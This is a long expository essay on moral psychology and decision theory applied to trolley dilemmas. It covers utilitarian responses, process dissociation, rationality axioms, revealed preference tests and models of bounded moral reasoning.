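The 36% who still gave the answer that utilitarianism demands may not all be utilitarians, since some may not have read the question carefully. When one person was on the main track and five were on the side track, 14% said John was required to turn the trolley towards the five. Unless these people had an unusual morality, they were probably not reading carefully. With about 50 people per question, all these percentages are rough.

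Sheskin and Baumard also take the one-for-one trade as evidence against utilitarian thinking. A utilitarian should find either of two equally good outcomes acceptable, yet only about a quarter of people accepted the switch. This evidence is weaker, because a utilitarian could object that John would have to live with having killed someone, or that he might fumble the switch. When the deaths are equal, even a small drawback makes switching the worse choice. It is harder to explain this way why people were much more willing to accept swapping one painting for another.

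Sheskin and Baumard offer two explanations. People may want to save as many lives as possible, but only by fair means. On this view, John can choose between workmen who are all on the tracks, but can't involve someone who was safe on a bridge. Or people may avoid visibly harming anybody because bystanders would condemn them for it. The studies don't show which explanation is right. On either one, the number of lives matters to people, but other concerns limit what they will do to save more.

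The same distinction affects how we read the 2016 result. Kusev and colleagues asked which option was more appropriate, and someone can choose the sacrifice while thinking that nobody is obliged to make it. An increase in such answers therefore needn't mean that anyone became a utilitarian, even temporarily.

### Indifference and concern

Two people can accept pushing a man to his death to save five others for very different reasons. One may hate the thought of killing him but decide that five lives matter more, while the other doesn't much mind killing him. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) describes both possibilities: people may have more control over their emotions, or they may have weaker emotions to control.

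The second route worried many psychologists. Bartels and Pizarro reported in 2011 that people with more psychopathic and manipulative traits gave more utilitarian answers, which is a problem for treating those answers as a standard of good moral judgement. Kahane and four colleagues (2015) then tested whether people who gave utilitarian answers also had the impartial concern that a utilitarian outlook should involve. They asked people whether they would give money to the poor in distant countries, whether their family or compatriots should come first, and how far they identified with humanity as a whole. People who accepted more sacrifices in the dilemmas showed no more of this concern than others, and less on some measures.

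This is good evidence that willingness to sacrifice someone doesn't measure commitment to utilitarianism, but weaker evidence about what motivates most people. If half of those who push did so out of concern and half out of indifference, the two groups could cancel out and leave no correlation. *Cold or calculating?* gives some support to such a mixture, concluding that people with more psychopathic tendencies accept these acts because they lack empathy, while many others find their own utilitarian judgements aversive.

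We may also learn something from people's actions that we don't learn from questionnaires. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which participants faced two cages wired to an electroshock machine. Five mice would apparently get a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button within 20 seconds. If the participant pressed it, one mouse would get the shock instead. Of those facing the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only read about the situation. Scores on earlier questionnaires didn't predict who would press it. The experimenters inferred a genuine concern for the greater good, but Quinlan and Cohen object that pressing a button doesn't show which kind of reasoning led to it. A shock to a mouse is also much less serious than a death.

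In 2018, Paul Conway and colleagues replied to Kahane's group, arguing that the usual score can't separate concern from indifference because it treats every acceptance of the sacrifice alike. When they measured the two tendencies separately, they found that sacrificial judgements do partly reflect concern for the greater good. Professional philosophers with utilitarian sympathies were also more likely to accept the sacrifice, so the dilemmas do detect utilitarian views in people who hold them. But philosophers know what trolley problems are meant to test, and may have given the answer that fits their stated view.

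### Separating the two tendencies

Conway and colleagues used a method called process dissociation, which needs two kinds of dilemma. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a crying baby. In the usual version, enemy soldiers will find and kill you and the other townspeople unless you smother the baby. In the other version, the soldiers will only make you all work in the quarries if they find you. Smothering the baby now leads to the worse outcome, so someone who cares about outcomes should refuse, as should someone who objects to killing.

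The method assumes that a person's answer comes about in two steps. With probability *U*, her concern for outcomes decides it. If that doesn't happen, then with probability *D* her objection to causing harm decides it, and she refuses. If neither decides, she accepts. This gives the chance that she rejects the harm in each kind of dilemma:

- where harm does not maximise welfare, P(reject) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
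- where harm does maximise welfare, P(reject) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*. Dividing the second by 1 − *U* then gives *D*.

Wu and colleagues gave six dilemmas of each kind to 1,170 young people in China. On average, participants accepted 46% of the harms that served the greater good and 32% of those that didn't, so they rejected 54% and 68%. If we treat the whole group as one person, *U* is 0.68 − 0.54 = 0.14, and *D* is 0.54 ÷ 0.86 = 0.63. Compare an invented group that accepts just as many of the useful sacrifices but hardly any of the pointless ones:

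| | Wu's participants | Invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept harm that serves the greater good | 46% | 46% |
| Accept harm that does not | 32% | 6% |
| *U* (concern for outcomes) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| *D* (objection to causing harm) | 0.63 | 0.90 |

An ordinary trolley experiment would show no difference between these groups, even though the invented group objects more strongly to causing harm and cares much more about the outcome.

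Wu and colleagues used the method to re-examine psychopathic traits. People who scored higher on primary psychopathy, which involves callousness and manipulation, had a lower *D* but no higher *U*. They accepted more harm, and nothing suggests they did so because it saved lives. This supports Conway's point that indifference and concern are separate. But people who scored higher on secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsive and antisocial behaviour, had a lower *D* and a higher *U*. The researchers had expected a lower *U*, and the higher one needs explaining if *U* is taken as a measure of kindness.

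The numbers also depend on the assumptions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin rejects half of the harms in both kinds of dilemma, which gives her a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.5, as though she had a moderate objection to killing. Someone who always says no because she doesn't like to interfere gets the highest possible *D*. A later version, the CNI model, adds a separate measure of the general preference for action or inaction. Quinlan and Cohen's main complaint applies to both versions. Neither allows for a person who tries to choose the better outcome and gets it wrong, so her mistake counts as a lack of concern.

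A high *U* doesn't make anyone a utilitarian, either. Kahane's ordinary person, who weighs the duty to save lives against the rule not to kill, might smother the baby to save the townspeople but not to keep them out of the quarries. These choices would give her a high *U*, which shows that she responds to what is at stake, but not that she counts everyone equally or would kill one person to save two. To this extent, Conway and Kahane can both be right.

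Process dissociation also gives the load hypothesis a better test, because distraction should lower *U* in particular. Conway and Gawronski found this effect in 2013 with 56 students, who had to remember strings of characters while they answered. Rehren pooled 12 such experiments, with 2,577 participants, and found an average effect on *U* of 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.23). Distraction may slightly weaken concern for outcomes, but too little to explain why people disagree about the footbridge dilemma.

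### What this would show about fuller descriptions

In the 2016 experiment, the sacrifice always saved five people at the cost of one. Without stories in which the sacrifice does more harm than good, we can't calculate *U* and *D* from it. We can work out what each explanation would predict, though. In the stories with a push, 10% of people accepted the sacrifice under the partial description and 77% under the full one. Suppose that people with the partial description have a *U* of 0.05 and a *D* of 0.95, which would give the observed 10%. The full description could then have produced the 77% by raising *U* alone or by lowering *D* alone:

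| | Partial description | Full, if only *U* changes | Full, if only *D* changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| *D* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Accept a push that saves five lives | 10% | 77% | 77% |
| Accept a push that does more harm than good | 5% | 1% | 72% |

The two predictions could hardly be further apart. An experimenter would only need to add a story in which, say, pushing the man to his death spares five workmen a broken arm, and describe it partially to some people and fully to others. If the full description makes people attend to the outcomes, even fewer should accept this push than before. If it works by making them forget that they are pushing someone, many more should accept it. (Nobody would expect as many as 72%, but even a modest rise would be revealing.)

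A lower *D* would suggest that the change came from the new answer options, which never mention the push and call both choices a sacrifice. A higher *U* would better support Kusev and colleagues' account, since it would mean that people had become more responsive to the facts. But the description could have made them more responsive either by removing a doubt or by saving them the trouble of working something out. To find out which, the experimenter would also have to ask people what they believed would happen on the track.

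## Utility maximisation as consistency of choice

Kusev and colleagues scored people as rational if they chose the sacrifice. In decision theory, however, whether a person is rational depends on how consistent her preferences are with one another. Each participant in the 2016 study gave only one answer to one dilemma, which can't show whether that person's preferences are consistent.

### The axioms

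Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what a person's preferences must be like if numbers are to represent them. They included preferences between gambles, since most choices have uncertain results, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
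- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

They proved that anyone who satisfies all four chooses as though she had given each outcome a number, weighted each number by the outcome's probability and picked the option with the highest average. Demski, in a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this "best-average-case decision making".

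The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be led into sure losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A. She ends up with what she started with, minus the payment, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

Completeness is more doubtful. The encyclopedia questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. People who have never thought about runaway trolleys may have no settled preference about them either. Many theorists have given up independence.

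None of the axioms mentions lives or welfare. A person who wanted as many deaths as possible could satisfy all four.

### Equivalent descriptions

The axioms apply to the options themselves, so anyone who uses the axioms assumes that rewording an option does not change preferences. Tversky and Kahneman call this requirement invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and consider it so basic that theorists assume it without listing it as an axiom. They had already written in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that a rational person's preferences should not reverse when the frame changes.

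They illustrate it with two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, but 22 are alive after five years. Among people who read these outcomes as numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

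Anyone who would switch treatments because of the wording has made a mistake, unless she is indifferent between them. But we can't tell which answer is the mistake, because surgery offers better odds of living five years but carries a risk of dying at once, and a sensible patient could choose either treatment.

Sometimes another principle does identify the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 either way. The worse pair was chosen by 73% of people and the better pair by 3%. When other people saw each pair already combined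 into a single gamble, they always chose the better one.

That principle is dominance, the rule of choosing an option that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever happens, and sometimes better. It does not settle the footbridge dilemma, where pushing is better for five people and worse for one.

Suppose that the partial and full descriptions used in 2016 were equivalent. The utilitarian response rose from 27% to 83% with the full description, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 56% of people would have answered the two versions differently. Unless they were indifferent, one of their two answers would have gone against their own preferences. Perhaps they all wanted the fewest deaths, and the short text obscured how to achieve that. Or perhaps they all objected to pushing, and the new answer options obscured the push. The axioms are compatible with both explanations,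 but Kusev and colleagues' argument requires the first.

The descriptions may not have been equivalent, though. Tversky and Kahneman treat descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. She may not, since she was asked for a comparison only in the full version.

### A price on killing

A person can count deaths and also care about whether she causes them. Let *D* be the number of people who die and *K* the number she kills herself, and give her this utility function:

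*U* = −*D* − *kK*

The penalty *k* measures, in deaths, how much she minds killing someone beyond the death itself. With five people on the track, pushing gives her a utility of −1 − *k* and refusing gives her −5. She pushes if *k* is below 4, refuses if it is above 4, and is indifferent if it equals 4. With *n* people on the track, the threshold is *k* = *n* − 1.

Someone with a *k* of 6 would therefore refuse to push to save five people but would push to save eight. She maximises utility as thoroughly as a person with a *k* of 0, who counts only deaths. Ines, who turns the trolley but won't push, has a *k* of 100 for pushes and 0 for switches.

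The penalty also raises the chance of success she needs before she will push. Someone who only counts deaths should push if that chance is above 20%. Someone with a penalty of *k* needs a chance above (1 + *k*)/5, which is 60% if *k* is 2. If a fuller description raises her estimate from 50% to 90%, she will switch from refusing to pushing, and her choices will still be consistent because only her information has changed.

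Evidence from outside trolley problems suggests that people care about what they do as well as the results. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) reviews experiments with anonymous, one-off games played for money. In these games, a preference for doing what one thinks right explains people's cooperation and truth-telling better than a concern for everyone's winnings does. So there is a reason to include *k* besides making refusals look rational.

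No finite *k* represents somebody who would never kill, however many lives it saved. She ranks options first by whether they involve killing, and uses the number of deaths only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity. Suppose she prefers nobody dying to a stranger dying in an accident, and prefers the accident to killing someone herself. Continuity requires that she like some gamble between nobody dying and killing someone exactly as much as the accident, but to her even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing is worse than the accident. She could never drive a car, because driving carries some risk of killing someone, and this is a reason to doubt that many people really hold this view. Her preferences can still be complete and transitive, so we can number any finite list of options from worst to best by her ranking. Tversky and Kahneman class continuity as one of the more technical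 assumptions.

### Restating a moral view as maximisation

Philosophers call the general version of this move consequentialising. They start with any moral view, work out which act it recommends in each situation, and rank the outcome of that act highest. The outcome has to include who did what, so a man dying because Ines pushed him is a different outcome from a man dying because a rock fell on him.

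Some moral views need a separate ranking of outcomes for each person. Suppose that Foot's judge could prevent five other judges from framing innocent people by framing one himself. If he must still refuse, his ranking has to put framing one person himself below letting the other judges frame theirs. The philosopher Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some moral views cannot be described as maximisation if everyone has to use the same ranking.

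Critics object that consequentialising makes the claim that an answer maximises utility empty. If pushing and refusing can both maximise utility, we learn nothing about either answer from that claim. Worse, the same method would let us count any framing effect as consistent choice. We could treat "not pushing" and "sacrificing five workmen" as different outcomes, so a person who accepts one and rejects the other would be consistent.

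The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one. The wording of an answer option would not count as such a difference, but whether one has killed somebody plausibly would. A critic who wants to exclude that difference needs a moral argument that killing is no worse than letting die.

This is a problem for Martin and colleagues' claim that fuller descriptions increase utility maximisation. If utility can include a penalty for killing, many of the people who refused may already have been maximising it. If it can include only the number of lives, the claim means only that people gave more utilitarian responses, which the percentages already showed.

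### Testing a series of choices

Consistency becomes testable when a person makes several related choices. Economists do this by changing prices. Suppose a donor has £12 to spend on vaccine doses for two towns, North and South. In one week a dose costs £1 for North and £2 for South, and in the next week the prices are the other way round. Here are the choices of two donors, with doses for North first:

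| Donor | Prices | Doses bought | Cost | Cost of her other week's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 2) | (2, 5) | £12 | £9 |
| Ana | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | £12 | £9 |
| Bea | (1, 2) | (8, 2) | £12 | £18 |
| Bea | (2, 1) | (2, 8) | £12 | £18 |

In the first week, Ana could have bought (5, 2) for £9 and spent the other £3 on extra doses. She bought (2, 5) instead, so if she thinks more doses are better, she must prefer (2, 5) to (5, 2). In the second week, she could have bought (2, 5) for £9 and still had money for extra doses, but she bought (5, 2). Her choices contradict each other, and no utility function that rises with the number of doses can explain them.

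Bea also bought different doses each week, but she couldn't afford (2, 8) in the first week or (8, 2) in the second. She never turned down one for the other, so her choices don't contradict each other.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains of choices. If someone's choices show, directly or through any number of steps, that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, then she must never choose *y* when *x* would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains it (Seror, 2024, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*). We have to assume that more is better, because someone indifferent between everything could make any choices without contradicting herself.

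GARP places no limit on what people want. A donor who always buys as many doses as possible would choose (12, 0) and then (0, 12). One who cares only about North would choose (12, 0) and then (6, 0). Both pairs of choices satisfy GARP.

### Compromises in a war dilemma

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, including Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides, applied GARP to a sacrificial dilemma. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight on with conventional weapons, in which case many soldiers will die, or bomb B's cities, in which case civilians will die but B will surrender sooner. It can also do some of each. In one scenario, the options were:

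| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 |

The two goods are civilians spared and soldiers saved, and the price is the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed. This price ranged from 1.17 to 7 across 21 scenarios. Fifteen of the scenarios offered options between the extreme choices.

The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and asked which option *felt* morally right. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. The other version said either that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered.

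| Pattern over 21 scenarios | Baseline | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always saved all the soldiers | 17% | 29% | 10% |
| Always spared all the civilians | 14% | 9% | 36% |
| Switched between these extremes | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Chose at least one compromise | 64% | 57% | 47% |

71% of participants compromised in at least one version. They changed their answers in a sensible direction, sparing more civilians when the soldiers had volunteered and fewer when the civilians had supported the war. These differences don't violate invariance, because the versions describe different facts.

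Between 71% and 78% of participants never violated GARP, depending on the version. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. However, anyone who always spares all the civilians or always saves all the soldiers automatically satisfies GARP, and these people made up 31% of the baseline group. The compromisers are a better test. Between 58% and 64% of them had no violations, and about 90% had seven or fewer.

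Guzmán and colleagues think people have an unconscious system that weighs competing moral values and finds the best available balance. They argue that nobody could stay consistent by deliberate reasoning, because they would have to track up to 435 relations between options, and that no fixed rule could produce consistent compromises.

But someone could satisfy GARP by following one simple rule, without thinking about the war. Suppose she always picks the middle option on the list and, where two options share the middle, picks the one that saves more soldiers. Her choices across the 21 scenarios never violate GARP. They are exactly those of a person who multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved and picks the highest product, breaking ties in favour of the soldiers.

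Most compromisers weren't following this rule. They chose an intermediate option only 58% of the time when one was available, and participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Still, choices that never violate GARP are weaker evidence of careful moral weighing than they seem.

The compromises count against equating rationality with the utilitarian response. Each civilian death saved more than one soldier in every scenario, so someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would always have bombed as much as possible. In the baseline version, 17% of people did this, and most of the others pursued a different goal just as consistently.

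They are also a problem for the view that people who refuse a sacrifice are obeying an absolute prohibition. Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012 that the emotional response against harm acts as a demand that people cannot weigh against other values. But someone who kills two million civilians when she could kill none is not obeying such a demand. Greene replied that dual-process theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are so consistent. It is fair to ask Greene for more detail, though the middle-option rule shows that consistency alone doesn't require a dedicated moral system.

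A utility function like Ines's also fits poorly here. If each civilian death counts as much as 1 + *k* soldier deaths, she should bomb as much as possible when bombing saves more than 1 + *k* soldiers per civilian killed, and not at all when it saves fewer. She would jump between extremes, as only 5% to 8% of participants did. To explain a compromise, we need a function in which each further soldier saved is worth fewer civilian lives than the one before. It isn't obvious why the three-millionth soldier should matter less than the first, but that is a question about what to value, which GARP doesn't address.

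Ordinary trolley problems hide these preferences by offering only the two extremes. Someone who would have preferred a compromise has to choose one, and she may be nearly indifferent between them. A small difference in wording could then change her choice.

Seror ran a similar test on 39 language models, all now old, putting five moral questions to them in 161 rounds with varying constraints on their answers. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random responders, compared with about two expected by chance. Their estimated ideal answers were mostly close to neutral, including on whether a few people may be put at risk to save many, so here too the consistent answers were not especially utilitarian.

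### From rational preferences to a sum of utilities

The axioms alone do not lead to utilitarianism, but Harsanyi showed in 1955 that they come surprisingly close with one addition. His aggregation theorem concerns a moral judge who ranks prospects on behalf of a whole group. It has three premises:

1. Each member of the group has preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The judge's preferences satisfy them as well.
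3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the judge. If some members prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the judge prefers it too.

Harsanyi proved that the judge must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This result isn't trivial, since the premises don't assume that utilities are added.

A small example shows where the addition comes from. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. In one prospect, a coin toss decides which of them lives. In another, it decides whether both live or both die. Ann has a one-in-two chance of living either way, and so does Ben. Both are indifferent, so the judge has to be indifferent as well. If *W* is the judge's utility, then

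½*W*(only Ann lives) + ½*W*(only Ben lives) = ½*W*(both live) + ½*W*(neither lives)

If we set the value of neither living at 0, then *W*(both live) = *W*(only Ann lives) + *W*(only Ben lives), so the value of saving two people is the sum of the values of saving each. A judge who wanted to be certain of at least one survivor would prefer the first coin toss, but the premises rule out that preference.

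If the judge gives everyone equal weight, and each of the six people in the footbridge case would lose equally by dying, she must favour the push. Ines can avoid this conclusion without violating any axiom of choice, because she rejects the third premise. Suppose one of the six will die, each with the same chance, either because Ines pushes him or because a rock falls on him. If the six care only about surviving, they are all indifferent between the two, but Ines prefers the rock. A utilitarian can fairly ask why her preference should count when it makes no difference to anyone affected. But that is a moral argument about whether anything matters besides what is good for people, and she may have an answer to it.

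The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark developed in 1991. Harsanyi's sum adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and these represent people's preferences between gambles. They need not measure how well off people are. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and everyone was cautious enough to choose gambles by the average *square root* of their welfare. The utilities in Harsanyi's sum would then be square roots:

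| Welfare of two people | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.5 |

The judge has to choose 5 and 5, although a utilitarian would choose 16 and 0. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and still isn't a utilitarian.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that we have no better measure of how much something matters to a person than the risks she would take for it. If "amount of welfare" means nothing beyond that, the sum is utilitarian after all. But that view of welfare doesn't follow from the axioms.

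Adding utilities across people also requires a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order and would accept the same gambles between them. The holidays could range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, but only from quite bad to bad for the other. Their choices would look identical, so a judge could not tell from those choices how to weight the two people equally.

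Sen and Weymark's objection matters less for the trolley problem than for utilitarianism in general. If all six people would lose the same amount by dying, five losses outweigh one whether we add up welfare or its square root. The footbridge dispute is mainly about Harsanyi's third premise.

### The kind of rationality that fuller facts can improve

Information can make people more rational in the sense that they choose what better serves their own aims. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible, and refused to push only because she had missed a fact, chooses better by her own standards once she has it. The 2016 result supports this reading only for people like her, and we don't know how many there were because nobody asked participants what they wanted or expected to happen. For someone whose *k* is 6, the same facts are a reason to keep refusing to push to save five people.

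The 2016 experiment doesn't show that the full description made people's preferences more consistent. Alzahrani's third experiment comes closer, because the same people answered every version and accepted the sacrifice far more often when they read the full description. If they regarded the versions as equivalent, their choices were inconsistent between versions but may have been perfectly consistent within each.

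An experimenter could find out by giving people a series of dilemmas with compromise options, like the war scenarios, and varying how many lives each death would save. Half the participants would read partial descriptions and the other half full ones. If those who read full descriptions violated GARP less often, the extra text would have made them more rational in the decision theorist's sense, even if they sacrificed fewer people.

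## Limited processing as a rational compromise

The axioms of decision theory ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone who satisfies them can compare all her options instantly, however many there are. Real people have to stop deliberating at some point. Several researchers have argued that stopping early can still be rational if further thought would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. If they are right, an answer can be both rational and a product of limited processing.

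Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to illustrate how fast the time needed for a decision can grow. Some ingredients are delicious alone and disgusting together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to imagine every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. The same difficulty arises with plans of action whose effects interact. Stenseke finds that most of the problems involved in applying moral theories, whether the theory is about consequences, duties or virtues, are intractable in this way, so any agent has to accept answers that are merely good enough.

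Unlike the salad bar, the footbridge dilemma has two options, and the experimenter tells people the outcome of each. If limited processing makes people refuse to push, the most likely reason is that they are applying a habit they formed on harder problems to an easy one.

### Rules as shortcuts

Psychologists call such habits heuristics, simple rules that save people from working everything out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that many moral rules are heuristics, which usually work well but go wrong when people apply them to cases they don't suit. A rule against killing would then be a good rule that gives the wrong answer in the footbridge dilemma. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer viewed heuristics more favourably in 2010. According to Friedrich's summary in *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025), Gigerenzer holds that moral behaviour comes from practical social heuristics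 and depends on the environment as well as the mind, so neither moral rules nor maximisation can explain it alone.

The two views are closer than they seem, since a rule can work well in most situations and still fail in the footbridge dilemma. They differ over what to compare the rule with. To say that a heuristic gave the wrong answer, we need to know the right one, which we usually find by calculating the consequences, but people also make mistakes when they calculate.

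Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, give an example from the play *Terror*. A fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner carrying 164 people because it is heading for a stadium holding 70,000. About 36% of the audience found him guilty. The pilot compared the numbers of people at risk, but the passengers might have overpowered the hijackers, and his act could weaken the general norm against killing. If so, following the rule against killing would have led to a better result than his calculation did, even by utilitarian standards.

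People may learn from experience which method works better in general, although no single comparison of this kind can show it. Maier and colleagues gave 2,328 participants in four experiments a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read what happened next. For some participants, the cost–benefit choice always turned out well and the rule-based choice badly, and for the others the outcomes were reversed.

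In the first experiment, the share of participants who made the cost–benefit choice rose from 52% to 68% over 13 dilemmas when that choice kept succeeding, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule kept succeeding instead. Many participants seemed to learn about the strategy as a whole and not just about particular acts, and what they learned carried over to real donations. This supports Gigerenzer's idea that people fit their rules to their surroundings. But such learning could also mislead them. The experimenters had arranged for one strategy never to fail, and a run of unusual luck could have the same effect outside the laboratory.

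### When to reconsider a rule

Chess players can't search every line of play, so they rely on principles such as "control the centre", but a good player drops the principle when she sees a forced checkmate. In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks think people should treat moral rules the same way. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and ask how someone with limited time should try to find it.

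Their answer involves two decisions. The agent first decides whether to think about breaking the rule, and only if she does think about it does she decide whether to break it. Suppose that following the rule is worth 0, and that breaking it is equally likely to gain 2*N* or lose 2*N*. If she thinks for long enough, she will find out which. She can then break the rule when that would gain 2*N* and keep it otherwise, so thinking is worth

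½ × 2*N* + ½ × 0 = *N*

on average. She should think if *N* is greater than the cost of thinking. If thinking costs 1 unit, she should follow the rule without a second thought when *N* is 0.1, and stop to think when it is 100. One of their examples is a friend who asks where his weapon is. It may not be worth pondering a lie in the ordinary case, but it is if he has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone.

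Agrawal and Danks offer this as an improvement on rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows from rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted them. Critics say that under this view, people must obey a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. If its defenders add an exception for every such case, following the rules leads to the same choices as calculating case by case. Agrawal and Danks avoid the first problem by letting the agent override a rule, and the second by counting the mental effort this takes against the benefit of overriding it.

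Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which threatens a regress. Proponents of the rational-compromise view reply that people only approximate that decision, perhaps with another heuristic, and admit that a complete theory must explain where that heuristic comes from.

They also explain why some rules feel so strong. Suppose a game of Russian roulette offers a five in six chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a one in six chance of death, worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who judges the game by imagining a few random rounds may never imagine a fatal one. She needs 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of imagining at least one death. She will do better if she imagines extreme outcomes more often than they occur. Under the sampling rule that Agrawal and Danks borrow from earlier work, she imagines each outcome half the time and needs only 14 rounds for the same certainty. (They say that one is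 enough, which appears to be a slip.) Pushing people off bridges nearly always ends in disaster, so a strong aversion to it may be sensible.

Someone who reads the footbridge story in an online survey gains little by working out whether this is the rare case in which pushing is best, because no lives depend on her answer. She can rationally keep to her rule. A full description reduces the effort needed to work this out, which could lead her to override the rule. On this account, the people who refused under the partial description in 2016 and those who accepted under the full one may all have put in a sensible amount of effort. But if the effort of thinking mattered that much, distraction and hurry should also clearly affect people's answers, and Rehren's meta-analysis found hardly any effect.

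Agrawal and Danks suggest that experience also affects how people answer. They conjecture that answers to trolley problems changed between 2000 and 2020 because the stories became well known and people developed finer-grained rules for them.

### Breadth, depth and regret

An agent who has decided to think must also choose what to think about. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a moral situation as a network of people or other entities, with links between those that affect one another. The *breadth* of an agent's thinking is the number of entities and links she keeps separate in her mind. Its *depth* is how many steps ahead she follows the consequences.

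Breadth and depth use up the same budget. In the simplest version of the cost formula, the cost is *b* + *bH*, where *b* is breadth and *H* is depth. With a budget of 60, an agent who tracks 6 entities and links can look nine steps ahead, but only four if she tracks 12 and two if she tracks 20.

*Moral regret* measures what these limits cost. It is the value of the best possible action minus the value of the action the agent chose, with both values worked out as an agent with unlimited resources would. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate it with a moderator of an online network who wants to reduce polarisation. The network contains two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can punish the extremists alone or the connector as well, but punishment causes resentment that fades slowly. Higher numbers are better:

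| Steps considered | Punish the extremists | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| All | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead punishes all three people, and her regret is about 0.32. One who looks ten steps ahead spares the connector, which is the best choice. But looking further ahead doesn't help a moderator who lumps the three together as troublemakers, because she must treat them alike and can't spare the connector.

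Kanwal and colleagues describe ethical theories as different ways of using limited processing capacity. Utilitarians consider everyone and simply add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object, follow the consequences for a few people in depth. Deontologists rule out some acts in advance, so they have fewer plans to compare. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures. They also think that some moral failings, such as neglecting distant strangers, may come from a rational use of limited capacity rather than from bad values, though they add that this doesn't excuse those failings.

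The researchers measure regret against a sum of welfare over time. By that standard, a deontologist's refusal can only be a shortcut, but a follower of Kant wouldn't describe it that way. The researchers say they aren't arguing for any particular values, and we could include "killed by Ines" in the description of the outcomes, as philosophers do when they consequentialise a theory. Refusing to push might then involve no regret.

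Thinking more steps ahead does not always favour pushing one person off the bridge to save five, either. A person who looks one step ahead sees five lives against one, but looking further might lead them to wonder how people would live together if anyone could be pushed off a bridge for the common good.

### The price of leaving a default

Friedrich's model expresses the compromise in a formula that economists and physicists had already used for bounded rationality, and he gives it a moral reading. An agent starts with a default, which he identifies with deontology, and departs from it to gain expected utility. Leaving the default takes effort because she has to process information.

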